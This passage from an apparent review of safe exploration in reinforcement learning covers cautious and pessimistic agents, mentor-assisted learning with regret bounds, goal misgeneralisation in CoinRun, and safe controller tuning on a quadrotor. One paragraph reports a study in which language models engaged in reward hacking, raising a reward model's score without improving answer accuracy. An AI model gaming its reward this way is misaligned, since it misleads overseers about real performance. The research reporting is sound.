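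A second example in the paper shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. At home, the agent can stay and receive a reward of c per step, or make a probe that gives no reward but reveals whether the world is good or bad. In the good world, one more step without reward leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. In the bad world, the same step leads to a reward of 0 forever, but the agent can decline it and receive c per step from then on.

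With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, staying at home is worth 5. Probing is worth 8.1 in the good world and 4.5 in the bad world, where the agent loses only one reward. With α = 0.1, the agent values the probe at only 4.5 even when it is 90 per cent sure that the world is good. This is because the low quantile includes only the bad world, and the backup evaluates later decisions using the agent's present beliefs, which leaves out what the agent would learn from the probe.

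The agent therefore stays at home, where every step looks the same in both worlds. If the world is good, its regret is 3.1 per step, or 3,100 after 1,000 steps, and this never slows down. (The figure exceeds the highest reward because Song and colleagues count the whole discounted future loss at every step.)

### Caution that fades

Their remedy is to raise the quantile over time, especially for actions the agent has neglected. After k policy updates, the quantile for action a in state s is

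α_k(s, a) = max{ 1 − δ · r_k(s, a) · ln(2k)/√k, α_min }.

The ratio r_k compares the number of visits to this state-action pair with the average over all pairs, where an untried pair is treated as having one visit. A larger δ keeps the agent cautious for longer, and α_min is the lowest quantile allowed.

One of the paper's experiments has 64 state-action pairs, with δ = 10 and α_min = 0.2. Every pair starts with a quantile of 0.2. After 900 updates, roughly the length of a run, a pair with an average number of visits is still at 0.2. A pair with a tenth as many visits has reached 0.75 and an untried pair is at about 0.96, so the agent has become optimistic about the actions it avoided earlier.

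Song and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret of this schedule is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Bayesian regret is an average over the worlds possible under the prior, so the agent can do worse in a particular world. The bound also includes a term for the regret added by early caution, which is proportional to δ. With the settings above and T = 4,500, that term alone is over a million, ignoring constants, although regret can't exceed 22,500 in this experiment. The bound therefore describes how regret grows in the long run but places no useful limit on it in runs of this length. In a separate test, raising δ from 5 to 15 actually lowered the final regret by about 3 per cent.

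The experiments compare the schedule with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and with a form of Thompson sampling. RiverSwim is a chain of states with a tiny reward at the start and a large one at the far end, which the agent can reach only by repeatedly swimming against the current. With six states, the agent with a quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start, while the agent with 0.5 reached the far end more often. With ten states, all three fixed-quantile agents stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. The scheduled agent reached the far end sooner than the Thompson sampling agent and had lower regret in both versions.

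The other environment is a variant of FrozenLake, a small grid with slippery ice and holes. It contains a shortcut that drops the agent into a hole 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Caution helped here, and all the quantile agents had lower regret than Thompson sampling. Among the fixed quantiles, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3, so too much caution could hurt performance even in a dangerous environment.

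An agent that tries to leave one of these holes succeeds with a probability of 20 per cent per step and gets out after five steps on average, so the holes are not traps. The schedule is designed for estimation errors and does not protect against a real trap. As the quantile for an untried action rises, the agent eventually takes that action, whether or not it leads to a trap. The √T bound doesn't rule this out, because it measures the agent's performance only on the states it reaches.

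In the 1,000-step example, if failure is a trap, waiting 100 steps before the trial raises the agent's average total from 270 to 293, still far below the 500 it would get by refusing the trial. If the agent loses only one step by failing, waiting lowers the average from 619 to 607. Waiting doesn't change the chance of failure, because the safe action provides no information about the trial. Early caution reduces that chance only if the agent gets evidence about the risky action, either from its cautious actions or from someone else, such as a mentor.

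### Preparing for the worst world

A schedule makes an agent less cautious over time. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making under uncertainty, can instead keep an agent cautious permanently. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to some questions but not others, and it assumes the worst case where it has no probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple agent of this kind and tests it on bandits with a dangerous arm.

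The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and plans for whichever kind of world would be worse. Both agents always choose the action they currently rate highest.

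| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but only matched one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent.

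The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. Under those conditions, choosing the higher-reward arm loses an average of 9.6 per round in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. Ignoring the value of information, this arm is the right choice if the probability of a risky world is below 4 per cent. The experiment's two priors, 1 and 99 per cent, are far from this threshold on either side, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prior is only slightly wrong.

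In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. The other arm behaves the same in both kinds of world, so pulling it never reveals which kind the agent is in. A Bayesian agent that starts just above the 4 per cent threshold can get stuck in the same way.

For a designer who cares only about average reward, the infra-Bayesian agent is the worse choice when most worlds are safe. If 1 per cent of worlds are risky, even losing 960 in every risky world would add only 9.6 to the Bayesian agent's average regret, while the infra-Bayesian agent loses about 40 in nearly every run. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution is easier to justify if a catastrophe is worse than any number can express, since it had no catastrophes in this setting.

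In another of the paper's experiments, the agent ignores evidence by design. The payout probabilities may change every round, but they stay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would do so even after seeing arm 1 repeatedly pay more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payout. But if there is no adversary and the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gives up 300 units over 1,000 rounds.

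### Training further after offline learning

Pessimism also becomes a problem when an agent that has learned from a fixed dataset continues its training in the real environment. The agent can now correct its estimates, but only for actions that its pessimism doesn't rule out. For bandits, Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that moves from pessimism towards optimism as the number of rounds grows. At any point, it does nearly as well as the better of LCB and UCB, so the designer doesn't need to know how long the agent will be in use.

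Neural networks make the transition from offline to online training harder. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied this transition on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand and walking a four-legged robot through a maze. They first trained agents offline with conservative Q-learning. They then tested the separate effects of dropping the penalty on actions outside the dataset and of no longer using the old data during online training.

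Agents without the pessimism penalty ended up with equal or higher success rates in all four tasks tested, so keeping the penalty slowed improvement or, at best, made no difference to the final result. Dropping the old data often made the success rate collapse soon after online training began. This happened to agents using standard conservative Q-learning, so the penalty alone did not prevent it. The main exception was a door task, in which the agent's success rate was already low.

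Estimates that are too low can contribute to a collapse in performance. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.7, but offline training has pushed its estimate down to 0.3. Online, the agent tries a second action worth 0.5, and its estimate for that action soon rises to 0.5, so it switches and does worse than before. *Cal-QL* (2023) calibrates the conservative estimates against a reference value. If the reference is 0.6, the estimate for the usual action can't fall below 0.6, and the agent has no reason to switch. Cho and colleagues found that tuning this method reduced the early collapse in two maze tasks, but not consistently elsewhere, and that the method often improved more slowly than others.

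Their own method, ANCHOR, mainly restrains the policy and keeps only a small part of the penalty on values. It subtracts β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the pretrained one. In the ideal case, the resulting policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_off(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β),

where π_off is the pretrained policy and Q is the current value estimate. Suppose the pretrained policy picks action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and B's estimate is now higher by 1. With β = 10, the agent picks B about 11 per cent of the time. With β = 1 this rises to 23 per cent, and with β = 0.2 to 94 per cent. A brief error in the estimates therefore does little harm while β is large. ANCHOR lowers β steadily to zero, after which the agent is free to move away from its old policy.

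Keeping β at its initial value prevented much of the early collapse but could limit the final success rate. Setting it to zero from the start caused large collapses in all three tasks of that comparison. ANCHOR was the most consistent at both avoiding early collapse and reaching a high final success rate. Its advantage was clearest when the pretrained policy was already good. Cho and colleagues' regret bound shows why, since the anchored phase adds regret equal to its length multiplied by the pretrained policy's shortfall per step. If the policy is 0.05 per step below the best, 10,000 anchored steps add 500 units of regret, compared with 5,000 if it is 0.5 below.

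ANCHOR didn't solve hard exploration problems. It failed to improve on the pretrained policy in a larger maze with rare rewards. These experiments also don't measure physical safety, because "catastrophic failure" in the paper means a fall in the success rate during the first 100,000 online steps.

The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether the task has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that weight predicted reward and uncertainty differently. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as the offline one, and the most optimistic when the rewards and the effects of actions had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps several policies and learns online which to use in each state. *The Three Regimes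 of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that what to preserve depends on whether the pretrained policy or the dataset performs better.

Some methods stay cautious by imitating the actions in the data. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) show that this can backfire once the original data are gone, because the agent then imitates its own recent actions. Its behaviour becomes less varied, so it collects less varied data, and the next round of imitation narrows its behaviour further. Freezing the model of the original behaviour broke this loop and substantially improved three methods across seven groups of tasks.

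There is early evidence of a related problem in language models. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model offline with three levels of conservatism, then trained each version online to score well with a learned reward model. The more conservative the offline training, the more reward hacking later damaged the model. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the real result, which here was the accuracy of answers to maths problems. With only three levels, however, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

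### Avoidance in people

People also have to decide how long to stay afraid of something. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) models this with two learning systems. One learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The other, a fear system, learns only about punishments and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the fear system's influence. This weight can be constant or follow the agent's recent prediction errors, so that fear is strong while outcomes are surprising and fades as they become predictable.

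In a simulated grid with painful squares, a constant ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent take longer to reach its goal. An agent with ω = 0.9 did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it wandered for a long time without finding the goal. The agent with variable fear was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and reached the goal much faster. Its ω levelled off at 0.42 because 10 per cent of its moves went in a random direction, which kept causing prediction errors. Such errors can come from either epistemic uncertainty or chance, so an agent that relies on them can stay afraid of something it already understands.

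Constant fear can reinforce itself by keeping an agent from learning the value of what it avoids, as happened in a maze with two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 0.1. The right one gives 1, but reaching it involves at least 0.5 in pain. The right exit is slightly better, even after discounting for the longer route. An agent without the fear system used both exits about equally. As constant fear increased, the agent went right less often, and the squares on that side gained less value from the large reward at the end.

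The researchers also tested 28 people in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a participant saw a jellyfish and either touched it or pulled back, and the wrong choice was more likely to result in a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the correct choice prevented the shock 80 per cent of the time. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from random choices.

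A model with variable fear fitted participants' choices and reaction times better than one with constant fear. But direct measures of their behaviour showed no significant effect, so the evidence rests on the comparison between models. Uncertainty also only decreased during the experiment, so fear might have faded simply because participants got used to the task. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable over time.

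## Can asking for help replace trial and error?

Asking for help can replace dangerous trial and error when a mentor already acts safely, and some agents can learn to do better than their mentor. In Heaven or Hell, one question to a mentor who knows the right action is enough. Longer tasks are harder because the agent is only useful if it learns to work without the mentor, but if it stops asking too early, it has to guess.

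### Letting the mentor explore

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in response to their theorem, never tries an action just to see what happens. At each step it either takes the action it currently rates highest or defers, letting the mentor choose. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

Mentee measures learning as information gain, the size of the change in its beliefs. Suppose a slot machine pays out with an unknown probability, and an agent initially considers every probability equally likely. The first pull has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After ten pulls, half of them successful, the expected gain from the next pull falls to 0.06 bits, and after 100 such pulls it falls to 0.007. Mentee applies this measure to its beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It considers periods of every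 length, because some facts take many steps to discover.

Mentee's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its probability of deferring kept returning to 10 per cent, it would gain infinite information over its lifetime, which is impossible. The probability of deferring therefore tends to 0. By then Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it would change its behaviour if it were getting less. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's.

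The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee does not plan further and further ahead over time. Mentee considers every computable environment, so the assumption about the environment is weak, but no computer could carry out Mentee's calculations exactly.

Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour has no safety guarantee. It may wrongly expect a high reward from an action it has never seen, take that action and end up in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions is a better solution wherever the supervisor can recognise them. But a person may fail to see the danger in a complicated sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves.

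They tested an approximate version of Mentee on the grids where three asymptotically optimal agents had fallen into traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps and collected more reward on average than the mentor and the other three agents. This mentor is easy to beat because it doesn't stay at a source of reward after finding one. Mentee was also given the information that each cell was empty or held a wall, a trap or a source of reward, which made it easier to generalise correctly.

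### Leaving every first time to the mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts on its own. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

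Suppose the agent's models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two. An action worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second counts as 0.1, so the agent prefers an action worth 0.5 in both. With β = 0.98, it would also keep the third model.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and computes the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

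A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose the event is a release of toxic gas from a chemical plant. One of the agent's models matches the real plant exactly until the first release, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before a release, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true model, so the ratio between their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model, any action that would cause a release has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a different action or asks the mentor.

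The designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for one of the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent causes it first is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the constant ratio. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, β has to be 0.99995 to keep this probability below 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with better beliefs. If that raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.9975 would be enough.

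The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent will probably not be the first to try a promising new treatment either. It no longer applies to a bad event once that event has happened, even if the mentor caused it by mistake.

Despite this caution, the agent's value eventually rises to at least the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to 0. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Neither result gives a limit on how long this takes, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

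### Learning more than the mentor knows

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains a regret bound by assuming a much simpler world. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy.

The mentor must be "sane", meaning that it only takes actions that do not reduce the best achievable long-run reward, which rules out entering traps. In every state, it must also take an optimal action with a probability above some ε. Otherwise it can choose poorly, as long as the agent can recover.

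The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the mentor.

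Suppose a warehouse robot's plan requires it to use a ramp, but under one of its hypotheses the mentor never uses the ramp, so the robot delegates to the mentor. If the mentor takes the ramp, the robot can reject that hypothesis and use the ramp itself from then on.

The agent's regret is small even compared with the best possible policy. With ten harmless slot machines, a mentor that picks one at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would earn only the machines' average payout, but Kosoy's agent finds the best machine. It can also learn good steps separately and combine them into a sequence that the mentor rarely completes. If the mentor takes the best action 10 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps, it completes the best sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

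This model discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so the agent has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The total regret is of order horizon^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order horizon^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000, or 0.03 per step, with only about 32 delegations.

The factors left out here make the worst-case regret bound about 90 times higher when there are 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1, and the quantity that measures the loss from recoverable mistakes is 1. The bound then exceeds the highest possible regret for any horizon below about 64 million steps. The protection holds only with high probability, because the agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable. If it wrongly discards the true one, it may treat a trap as safe.

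### Surviving every round

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues replaces beliefs about the whole world with a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product

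μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T),

where xₜ is the input and yₜ the action in round t. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

If the payoff, meaning the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is 0.999 in every round, the average loss is only 0.001, but the probability of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows, whereas most regret guarantees require only the average regret to do so. The agent can meet this stricter requirement because the designer knows T and makes the agent more cautious from the start when the run is longer. The agent never sees the payoffs, since people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

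The main assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in the agent's payoff at x between taking the mentor's action for x and taking the mentor's action for another input x′. Suppose the inputs are the sizes of spots on X-rays and L is 0.01 per millimetre. Applying the mentor's advice for a 3-millimetre spot to a 3.1-millimetre spot then changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. If the danger rises sharply at 3 millimetres, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and the inputs must be described in a way that places the two spots further apart.

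### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalisation alone does not let an agent safely become independent. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor a question tends to 0, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe, while the agent almost certainly causes one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

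The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has a payoff of 1 everywhere. The other action's payoff is also 1 at both ends but slightly lower in the middle. Because the payoffs are equal at the boundaries, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer about one section therefore provides no information about any other.

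Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 90 per cent of the sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action lowers the payoff by an average of only 0.000025, but about 450,000 of them reduce the probability of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong actions would be so close to safe that an agent choosing wrongly every time would still have about a 78 per cent chance of surviving.

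### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The mentor in this proof follows an arbitrarily complicated policy. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works when the agent knows a simpler class of policies that includes the mentor's. A common measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c leads to an operation on the smaller of two spots but not on the larger.

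A class with a finite VC dimension is simple enough if the inputs are also spread out, so that no small region is too likely. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even rules with a single cut-off do not meet.

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for learning from advice, with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

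1. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With a fixed probability, the agent also asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. The agent looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes. If there is none within a distance of ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
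3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The second step depends on the action as well as the input. If the mentor has seen many similar patients but never operated on one, the agent has to ask before operating.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes to about Tε, and the familiarity check limits the loss from each mistake to about L · ε^(1/n). Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and a number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The results for T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

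| Dimensions of the input | Distance that counts as familiar | Mistakes | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

Over a million rounds in ten dimensions, the agent asks for help about 72 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect mentor, the regret factor of 0.52 would still allow it to cause a catastrophe in about half the rounds, and lowering that factor to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² rounds. The bound also includes a logarithm, which multiplies the regret by about 14 for a million rounds. This raises the bound to 0.14 in one dimension and to more than 1 in ten, where it no longer guarantees anything.

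### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish very little. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in MDPs with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. It defines regret as the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the reward the agent earns. An agent that gets permanently stuck with low reward, when the mentor would have reached lasting high reward, therefore accumulates regret at every later step.

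The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct action after every round and shows that the algorithm still works when it sees the correct action after only a random sample of rounds. The second adds the familiarity check, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

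The last stage is surprising, because a robot that never moves avoids many catastrophes without earning anything. But since the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use payoffs that reflect how likely the agent is to reach the same kinds of states as the mentor. With these payoffs, a robot that stood still when its mentor would have moved would do badly. Local generalisation must also hold for transitions, so the mentor's action for one state must lead to nearly the right outcomes in a similar state.

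A single deviation can leave the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run, so the regret for reward can be about T times the regret for catastrophe, where T is the number of steps. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension. For a million steps, each is about 32,000 in one dimension, or 3 per cent of the maximum, and about 534,000 in ten dimensions. The bounds apply to a mentor of any skill level, but they compare the agent only with that mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy.

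Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent has to search a very large set of candidate policies, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. They suggest starting with a dataset of earlier experience, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### An agent that asked too late

The algorithm also requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Suppose the agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and recognises 99 per cent of them as unfamiliar. If each of the ten it misses carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

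*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

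The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places. At any step, the first agent could ask it for the next action. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask, testing each on 1,000 levels. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Two others used an anomaly detector on either the game image or the agent's internal representation of it.

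Every rule did better than never asking. But asking at random worked significantly better than the five rules based on uncertainty, and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The agent that asked when uncertain did so mostly after it had passed the coin, when it reached the wall at the far right and found no coin there. The detector that used the image did only slightly better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels.

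The researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. This would rarely be possible in practice, but it shows how well asking could work. Both controllers did far better than all the other rules and better than the mentor playing alone.

| What the controller saw | Asked when the coin was in view | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
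| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The second controller asked for help mainly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. In training, the agent could succeed by running to the right, so it did not need to represent the coin. No rule can detect a misplaced coin from a representation that leaves coins out. The evidence that the representation omits the coin is indirect and comes from one game and one training method. The representation was still useful, since asking near ledges worked very well.

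The success of random questions fits the design of Plaut and colleagues' first algorithm, in which Hedge asks at random even when an input looks familiar. In one dimension, these random questions account for most of the 100,000 questions. They can reveal a mistake that the familiarity check misses, but only after some delay, and the first such mistake may be catastrophic.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent trained without a mentor and could call on one only in unfamiliar test tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. To choose between methods before the test, the researchers let the trained agent play the mentor for a deliberately weaker version of itself. This selection procedure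 worked well, so they attribute the remaining gap mainly to the methods considering only simple kinds of rules for when to ask.

### A mentor's skill and time

An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's risk of catastrophe. If the mentor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, even an agent with no regret will probably cause one within 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide an almost perfectly safe mentor for it.

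Learning from a bad expert can be worse than learning without one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates agents that learn from an expert's results. An expert who makes random mistakes slows learning and, at worst, provides no benefit. An expert who usually acts as if the world were different can leave the agent with more regret than it would have had alone, because the agent comes to believe the wrong things about the world.

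Consistent errors are easier to correct. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for expert answers and learns to correct them. In one example, the expert's answer is too high by 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a number the learner can see. A learner that knows this formula can subtract the error and get the right answer. To discover the formula, however, it needs evidence of the right answers, and evidence of a surgeon's consistent mistake might come only from harm to patients.

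Even under the more favourable bounds, the agent would need a lot of the mentor's time. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions per second makes a million in about 28 hours. If it asked 100,000 questions in that time, it would ask one per second, and the mentor would in effect be driving the car. At 30 seconds per answer, the mentor would need over 800 hours to answer them all. The theory also assumes that the agent can always wait for the answer before it acts.

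Danesh and colleagues account for this by deducting part of the reward whenever the mentor is in control. At the largest deduction, an agent that hands over the entire task earns about zero. Their agents can also take back control, so the mentor needs to help only with the difficult part. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) similarly penalises unnecessary questions, since an agent that asks too many can be slower than a person working alone. Leading AI agents passed 75 to 89 per cent of its tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. Training improved one model's questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks.

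The mentor's skills also limit what the agent can learn safely. Kosoy's agent can turn a mentor's occasional good choices into a consistently good policy, but its regret bound grows without limit as the probability of those choices approaches zero. If the mentor never takes the best action in some state, the agent never gets the evidence it needs to treat that action as safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything its mentor would never do. For example, neither agent can learn to use a new surgical technique until a surgeon is willing to try it.

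## What have experiments on robots and simulated control shown?

Experiments have shown that a robot can improve a working controller on real hardware while staying within a stated safety limit, if it starts from safe behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from small systems, such as a quadrotor with two adjustable settings and a remote-controlled car. Most results on harder tasks, such as walking or steering from camera images, come from simulation, and the programs used for these tasks only approximate the algorithms in the safety proofs.

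### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot. They tuned the controller of a small commercial quadrotor, the program that turns measurements into commands. It set the desired tilt to

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v,

where x is the position, r the target position and v the speed. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the quadrotor reacts to each.

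In each trial, the quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre. Its score combined position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. The starting gains, both −0.4, gave a stable but poor flight. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, some of them certain to cause a crash. The safety threshold had to be slightly worse than the starting controller's score; otherwise, the algorithm could not have certified any other pair as safe.

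None of the 30 pairs of gains that the algorithm tried fell below the threshold, and with the best pair the quadrotor reached its target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, where its uncertainty was greatest, and made the quadrotor unstable.

They dropped SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, which they would have had to choose, and certified gains as safe using only the Gaussian process, with an interval of two standard deviations on each side of the mean. To find expanders, their version adds an imaginary result equal to the upper bound for a pair of gains, then checks whether the added result would certify any new pairs.

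### A crash despite the safety limit

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a longer study, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits separate from the reward. They tuned two settings of a different controller, a time constant (lower values make it correct errors faster) and a damping ratio. The reward was based on how closely the quadrotor followed its target position.

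When the safety limit also used only this tracking error, the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, down from 0.9 at the start. Such aggressive settings amplify measurement noise. The quadrotor crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the experiment. The first study's score had penalized violent flight by also counting speed, tilt and rotation, which the tracking error left out.

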